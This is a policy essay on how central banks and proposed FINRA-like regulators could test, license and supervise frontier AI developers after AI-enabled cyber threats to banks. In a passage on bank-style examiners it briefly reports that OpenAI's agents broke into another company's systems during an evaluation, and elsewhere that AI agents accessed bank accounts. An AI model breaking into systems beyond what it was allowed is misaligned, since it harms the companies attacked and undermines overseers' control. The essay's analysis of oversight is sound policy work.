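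However, the Bank depends on tests that others design. AISI's test on a simulated network, for example, could not show whether Mythos Preview could alter the account records of a particular British bank. To find out, someone would have to combine AISI's knowledge of the model with confidential knowledge of the bank's systems.

AISI also seems to need developers' cooperation, since in October the government was still seeking a power to inspect AI companies. The Bank might therefore lose its best source of information about a new model if the developer decided not to submit it to AISI.

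### Scenarios and system-wide tests

The FPC used three indicative scenarios to study how AI-enabled attacks might affect financial stability. The scenarios depend on the factors in Bailey's July letter: how fast firms fix flaws, which capabilities improve and how soon attackers get the models.

These factors interact. For example, criminals who get a model six months after banks have used it to repair their systems will find fewer flaws to exploit than if they steal it in its first week, when nearly all the flaws may remain. If the model is also better at writing attacks than at repairing software, even a six-month head start might not be enough to protect the banks.

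Cyber risk varies across the three scenarios, but in all of them AI may greatly increase the number of flaws that banks have to assess and fix. The Bank can therefore press banks to patch faster and more safely without knowing which scenario is most accurate. It cannot use the scenarios to estimate how likely a successful attack is.

The Bank also plans to include AI in its system-wide cyber stress tests. In these tests, the Bank describes a severe attack, and firms work out how they would respond and how long they would take to restore services. The Bank can then look at the effects on other firms and the economy without anyone having to attack a live system.

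Bailey expects future tests to focus more on attacks that disrupt several firms at once or spread through shared suppliers, and on how little time firms may have to respond. Suppose an attacker corrupts records at three banks and at a software company that serves twenty others on the same morning. Each bank may have planned to call in the same few specialists, a problem it would not discover by testing only its own plan.

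The Bank is considering whether to expect stronger recovery arrangements for the most important services. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reinstalls its systems from scratch in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while the main system is down. Both would be expensive, but the Bank has authority over the firms that would have to build them.

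The Bank bases these tests on an attack it imagines, so banks may pass a test that is too easy if the Bank underestimates what the next model can do. The Bank therefore needs current information from AISI and developers even when it is testing only banks.

### Summoning executives and publishing warnings

Officials can also try to influence companies without legal powers. They called in bank executives in April 2026, then spent much of the year issuing warnings. In September, Bailey called the latest advances in frontier AI an "OMG moment" (Hunt and Koopman, 2026, *Andrew Bailey*). Two weeks later, he called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

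This probably helped to make banks act. A warning can reach every bank's board in a day, long before a regulator could write a rule, and by July many British firms were using AI to strengthen their defences. How much officials contributed is uncertain, because the banks had good reason to protect themselves after Anthropic's announcement.

Informal pressure works on banks partly because supervisors also have formal powers over them. When Buch asked the largest euro area banks for plans by 31 October, the banks knew the ECB could examine them and impose requirements if the plans were poor. A developer can ignore a central banker's speech without breaking the law or facing a penalty.

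Bailey, the Bank's governor, discussed Mythos with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been surprised by how fast the model had advanced. Such conversations can give a governor information that no bank has. But Amodei could choose what to tell him, and although Anthropic seemed willing to help British banks, most of them still had no access to the model by mid-July.

Informal pressure also has fewer safeguards than a formal order. A company can usually demand reasons for an order and appeal it, but an official who makes a request by telephone may leave no record of it. Repeated warnings can become less effective if no major attack follows.

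The Commerce Department's order made Anthropic disable two models within hours, a much faster effect than any of the central bankers' warnings had. The order relied on a power over exports that financial regulators do not have.

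## Proposals for a regulator with direct authority over developers

Most of the powers financial regulators have over AI developers cover only the services those developers sell to banks. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey therefore asked governments to address the models themselves. By then officials and developers in Washington were already discussing a new regulator, and the most popular design was an industry-funded body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. It was still a proposal in early December.

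### Bailey's letter to the G20

Bailey wrote as chair of the FSB, just before G20 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina. Fitzgerald quotes his complaint that "many jurisdictions do not have the protocols in place" to control how companies build and launch frontier models (*New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Such protocols might specify who tests a new model, how long before release the tests happen, who learns the results, and who can delay the launch.

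He asked governments to take "appropriate steps" to support the safe release and deployment of AI models as a priority, according to the Financial Stability Board (2026). His requests to financial firms were about resilience, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) lists better handling of software flaws and the ability to rebuild critical systems from bare metal. The finance ministers who received the letter were better placed to act on the request about models because they, unlike most central bankers, can propose legislation.

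The FSB, which brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, cannot make a developer submit to a test or a member country adopt common principles. It could write such principles, compare countries' testing rules, or arrange for supervisors to warn one another about a dangerous model. It said only that it was looking at what steps it could take within its mandate and expertise.

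"Appropriate steps" could mean anything from a voluntary test to a licence. The United States had tried the voluntary version three months earlier.

### The June executive order

In early June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The review covers risks to national security. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A developer could refuse the review, or go through it and ignore the results, without breaking the law.

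On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes institute fellow Adam Thierer, who suspected that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Anthropic and OpenAI objected that the government's interventions were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal.

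Within a month, developers had therefore seen a review that could not be enforced and the use of a legal power that had no settled procedure. This gave them a commercial reason to want a regulator, since a company can plan for a 30-day test more easily than for an order issued without warning.

### How FINRA gets its force

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, examines the firms and punishes violations. Its members fund it. Although it is called a self-regulatory organisation, its rules bind members with the force of law.

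FINRA's rules have that force partly because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. The rules also have the SEC's authority behind them, since FINRA generally needs SEC approval for a new rule and the SEC can add to or delete from existing ones.

Suppose FINRA's examiners find that a broker has been overcharging customers. FINRA can fine the firm, and expel it if it won't pay. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If it loses, it can't just carry on outside FINRA, because expulsion closes most of the brokerage business to it.

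An AI version would need compulsory membership, because otherwise a developer that disliked a test result could leave and release its model anyway. It would also need a government supervisor, because otherwise a private body would be deciding what its members' competitors may sell, which raises constitutional and antitrust problems.

### Three versions of the plan

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal on 14 July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had suggested the idea in April, wrote the most detailed design. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) builds the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates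 models.

| | Hassabis | Bessent, as reported | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Not reported | By law, any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations |
| Who supervises | Federal government | SEC | A new agency built from part of CAISI |
| Who pays | Leading developers | Undecided | Companies that supply computing power, through a levy |
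| Who has a say | Independent experts and the open-source community, and presumably developers | AI companies and Wall Street firms | A board with an independent majority and elected industry members |
| Power over release | None at first, later a condition of distribution in the US | Undecided | Models must pass tests before use, even inside the company |

Hassabis proposes that developers submit models about 30 days before release, an arrangement similar to that in the June order. The new body would test the models alongside government agencies and national laboratories, and the tests would become compulsory once they had proved effective. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive supports the proposal and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk have commented favorably on it.

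Of the three proposals, only Bessent's would give financial firms a formal role in setting safety standards. Banks want fewer AI-assisted attacks, so they could insist on tests against the kinds of software they run, for example. But nobody has reported which tests the plan would require.

Thomas would give the new body much more to do. Its staff would audit how a developer selects data, trains a model and monitors it after release. The government supervisor could ask the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. It could also suspend a model already on the market.

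### Where the plan stood in early December

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in late August that administration officials had circulated a draft executive order internally before progress stopped. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) added that the White House was still working out its approach and was considering a ban on Chinese open models.

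Events in September pointed away from a regulator. Bessent told CNBC that the government would not become a "liability shield" for developers, which "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the industry alongside its order on the term "super intelligence". The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

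Pressure on Congress grew in October after reports that AI agents had accessed bank accounts, which *AI regulation push gains steam ahead of midterms* (Alexis, 2026) described as the latest in a string of such developments. But by early December there was no public sign that Trump had signed the draft order or that Congress had passed a law creating the body, which Hassabis had wanted running before the end of the year.

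An executive order could invite developers to join a new organisation, and the president could perhaps refuse to buy from those that stayed out, but only Congress could make membership compulsory for the whole industry. The new Congress that meets in January will have to decide whether to require it.

### Would developers control their own regulator?

FINRA's record is open to criticism. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, thought at least 13 qualified.

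FINRA is also trying to give the industry more control. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) shows that its board now has 10 seats for industry and a larger number for the public. On 2 November it asked the SEC to approve a board on which industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) traces the public majority to a 1996 case, in which the SEC found that firms trading on the Nasdaq market had exercised undue influence over FINRA's predecessor. FINRA replies that this conflict ended when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006. Even so, the request comes at an awkward time for anyone who presents FINRA as a model of independence.

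Thomas has several answers to the risk of capture. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, so neither group could fill the board with its allies. He also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals, since each rule costs some companies more than others.

The answer about rivals is weaker than the others. Although developers compete, they share an interest in cheap tests and quick approvals, and a handful of companies can coordinate more easily than FINRA's thousands of members.

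His funding plan is better. Suppose the body employs 100 engineers at $1 million each, Thomas's benchmark for good ones. If five developers split the $100 million bill equally under a voluntary scheme, each pays $20 million and can threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. If customers spend $500 billion a year on computing power, a 0.02% levy would raise the same amount without giving any developer that leverage.

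*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares developer funding to the credit-rating business before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but use only neutral money to define what counts as safe. This would protect the most important decisions, but someone would have to find the neutral money every year.

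Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. That seems right, since FINRA works as well as it does partly because the SEC can investigate and punish brokers directly.

### Private power and the Constitution

Congress cannot give government power to a private body without supervision, but courts have allowed private organisations to help regulate if public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

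An AI body that blocked a model would face a similar challenge, with far more money at stake. Making its important decisions wait for government review is the obvious solution, and Thomas would have the supervisor approve every rule, but this would sacrifice some of the speed that was one of the main reasons to use a private body. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the idea by arguing that frontier AI moves on "a different clock" from federal rulemaking.

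If the body refuses to certify a model on 1 March, and the supervisor and then a court each take 60 days to review the refusal, the developer gets its answer at the end of June. By then it may have moved on to a newer model. If it could release the original model during the appeal, the refusal would not protect anyone.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects a single AI body to slowly turn into a government agency, citing the history of stock exchange regulation. In the 1930s Congress gave the exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves, and the SEC's chairman compared the government's role to keeping a shotgun behind the door. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation had proved inadequate. The Cato Institute would prefer several private evaluators, each answering to an agency that knows the subject, such as the federal cybersecurity agency for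 hacking. Under this plan, only government could fine a developer or stop a release, under fixed deadlines.

Splitting the work among four evaluators would bring in more expertise, but a developer might have to satisfy all of them before a launch, or might try to pick the most lenient one. A common minimum standard, which the Cato Institute wants CAISI to set, would limit how lenient an evaluator could be, but developers might still face four sets of tests.

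Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. This objection is harder to fix by changing the regulator's design. The Constitution requires people who wield real executive power to take office through a process such as presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, and FINRA's officials do not take office this way. Morgan's organisation has made the same argument in a pending court case.

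The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas likes the model because it puts the board beyond the president's reach, so AI policy wouldn't swing with every election. Morgan argues that this independence makes the arrangement unlawful. If courts agreed with him, Congress could let the president appoint the board, but the board would then have little independence left. FINRA is still operating for now, so Congress could reasonably take the risk, but it would be wise to write the law so that the testing programme survives if a court strikes down the board.

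Antitrust law is a separate obstacle. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Thomas's law article on self-regulation, treats it as the central limit on private governance of AI. Rival developers that agreed to hold back their models could look like a cartel, so Thomas wants Congress to exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law.

### Is the SEC the right supervisor?

The SEC has more experience than any other agency in supervising a body like FINRA, but its staff judge disclosures, trading and the conduct of brokers. Thomas points out that the SEC lacks both the technical expertise to assess a model's hacking or biological capabilities and the systems this work requires for handling secret information.

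Supporters can reply that the new body's engineers would test the models, and the SEC would only check that the body followed fair procedures and enforced its own rules. This is a reasonable answer for routine decisions, but it fails in a dispute, because a supervisor that must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release has to understand the evidence on both sides.

The SEC's existing authority over self-regulatory organisations covers the securities business. An AI body's rules would not bind developers just because the body reported to the SEC or because a listed developer had disclosure duties, unless Congress said so.

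CAISI knows more about models but would be an unstable base for a regulator. Kahn reported in July that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months and that the center was thought to have lost influence in fights within the administration. Thomas concedes that every candidate has drawbacks, including the Commerce Department's habit of promoting industry.

The body would hold information unlike anything FINRA has, whoever supervises it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that early access to every developer's models would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A stolen test of a hacking model could show an attacker how to get into a bank, a more serious harm than the embarrassment a stolen FINRA report might cause a broker.

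### Starting without a licence to take away

Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests, so the body would have nothing to withdraw from a developer that failed one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now directs research at the safety organisation LawZero, told Kahn he understood the pragmatic case for starting this way but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the system compulsory.

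Starting with a voluntary test has advantages. There is still no agreed way to measure a model's safety, and a compulsory test that turned out to be meaningless would be hard to defend in court. The government could also reward participation in the meantime, for instance by buying only models that had passed. Bank supervisors could add pressure by asking banks why they used a model that had not passed.

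These incentives work on developers that want government and banking customers, but not on one that publishes its weights for free, possibly from another country. Thomas would ban American cloud companies from hosting foreign models that had not passed, and have the supervisor keep a register of approved open-weight models. He expects this to cover most business use but not to stop a determined individual. The measures would therefore be weakest against criminals trying to attack banks, the danger that alarmed central bankers in April.

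### What bank supervision could offer

Bank supervision is another possible model, alongside FINRA. Supervisors monitor the largest banks continuously, and some of their methods would suit AI developers better than a test before each release.

A bank needs a licence to take deposits, and a regulator can revoke that licence. A licence for a developer would cover the company rather than each model, which makes sense when models change every few months. The developer would have to show that it could secure its weights, test its models and stop a release if something went wrong. The usual objection is that licences protect established companies, because newcomers can't afford the paperwork. A high threshold deals with much of this problem. Thomas's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and any company that can pay for a training run that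 large can pay for compliance.

Revoking a licence is harder. When a bank fails, the authorities can move its deposits to another bank over a weekend. If a regulator closed a developer, the payment agents running on its models might stop the same day. A licensing law would therefore need to provide for an orderly closure, for example by keeping an older, safer model running for existing customers.

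Basing examiners at the developer would probably be the most useful practice to borrow from bank supervision. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full-time on each of the eight largest US banking groups. They read internal reports, met managers regularly and asked about things that no standard form covered. The OCC stations examiners inside large banks, while British supervisors mostly visit.

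One argument for assigning examiners to AI developers is that much of the danger may arise before release. A company may use a new model in its own research for months, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July during an evaluation rather than after a launch. A test 30 days before release would miss such an incident. A fixed test is also easier to prepare for than an examiner who can ask to see anything. Assigning 20 examiners to each of five developers would take only 100 people.

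But examiners who spend years inside a company can start to see things its way, or hope for a job there. Rotating examiners regularly and limiting their later employment both help. Their findings are also useless if nobody acts on them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023.

Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, partly so that a bad rating doesn't cause depositors to run. AI regulators would have a better reason for confidentiality, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers. Secrecy should still have limits, and the regulator could publish whether a model passed and what it should not be used for while withholding the methods of attack. It would also need legal permission to share findings with central banks. The ECB has found it difficult to get permission under EU law to share findings in the other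 direction.

Finally, bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a practice, and can issue temporary orders that take effect immediately. An AI regulator would need the same speed but would have to act earlier, because a developer cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a bank can usually reverse a bad lending policy.

An AI regulator would also find it harder to say what justifies an order. Bank supervisors can draw on capital ratios and the lessons of a century of bank failures. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that a certificate quickly goes out of date as the system changes. This weakens the case for requiring models to pass a set test more than the case for continuous supervision, because an examiner can judge whether a company is following its own safety procedures before anyone agrees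 on the best way to test its models.

### Amodei's outline

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposes something closer to bank supervision than to FINRA. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside developers and give the government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

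The power over training is the biggest difference from Hassabis's plan, in which the body tests a finished model. By then the developer has paid for the training, and the weights could be stolen. The waiting period addresses another problem that a release test would miss, which is that a developer could use a model to speed up its own research without ever selling it.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*. In July he had seen merit in the FINRA idea and preferred it to direct government regulation. His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford to comply with rules that a smaller company might not survive. But a delay that starts when a company has a much stronger model holds back the leading companies most, including Anthropic, which makes the plan far less self-serving than one that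 exempted them.

A better argument against the waiting period is that, if it bound only American developers, foreign competitors could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. In an earlier essay, in September, Amodei called for US government support to coordinate safety standards globally, which no domestic regulator could do alone.

### A wider mandate or a separate regulator

State attorneys general wrote to Congress in September to warn that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance. The attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach. Their letter is not binding. Putting agentic AI back into the guidance would change what examiners ask banks, but it would not give examiners authority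 over developers.

Congress could go further and give the banking agencies direct authority over AI developers. These agencies already have examiners, lawyers and enforcement procedures, and they know which systems banks can't operate without. A new agency could take years to hire its staff, while the models improve every few months.

Financial regulators would still be a poor choice to control training and release. Many supervisors already doubt their ability to assess AI tools. Advanced models could also harm sectors other than banking. If the Federal Reserve could delay a model because it threatened payment systems, regulators of health and energy would want the same power, and a developer might need several permissions for one launch. A central bank would also be responsible for approving a model that later helped someone make a biological weapon, a risk it isn't equipped to judge.

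A separate AI regulator could hire people who understand the models and could weigh every kind of harm together. It might know very little about banks, so the law would have to give financial authorities a definite role. Suppose the regulator finds in testing that a new model can break into payment software that 40 banks use. The central bank knows that those banks need 45 days to repair the software without interrupting payments. If the review lasts 30 days, the regulator could give the banks early access to the model and hold back the general release for another 15 days.

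Financial authorities should be able to ask for such a delay, and the AI regulator should have to reply within days and give reasons if it refuses. FSOC's recommendations to other agencies work in a similar way, though the agencies get 90 days to answer, which is much too long here. Without a duty to reply, the regulator could ignore the central bank's advice. The ECB has no right to such a reply when it approaches the EU's AI Office.

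Congress could at the same time widen financial regulators' powers by stating that the Bank Service Company Act covers AI models that process payments or account records. Examiners could then check the service a bank receives, while the AI regulator would handle the model's training, general capabilities and release. Their work would overlap when a weakness in the model affected both areas, but sharing evidence about one flaw is much easier than asking bank examiners to become experts on every danger AI poses.

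None of this would automatically help banks in other countries. An American regulator would hear about a dangerous model first and might warn only American banks. British lenders had reason to fear this while they waited for Mythos. The FSB reports that Bailey wants safe release and deployment "on a global basis". FSB members could start agreeing which foreign supervisors to warn, and how soon, before any country passes a law.
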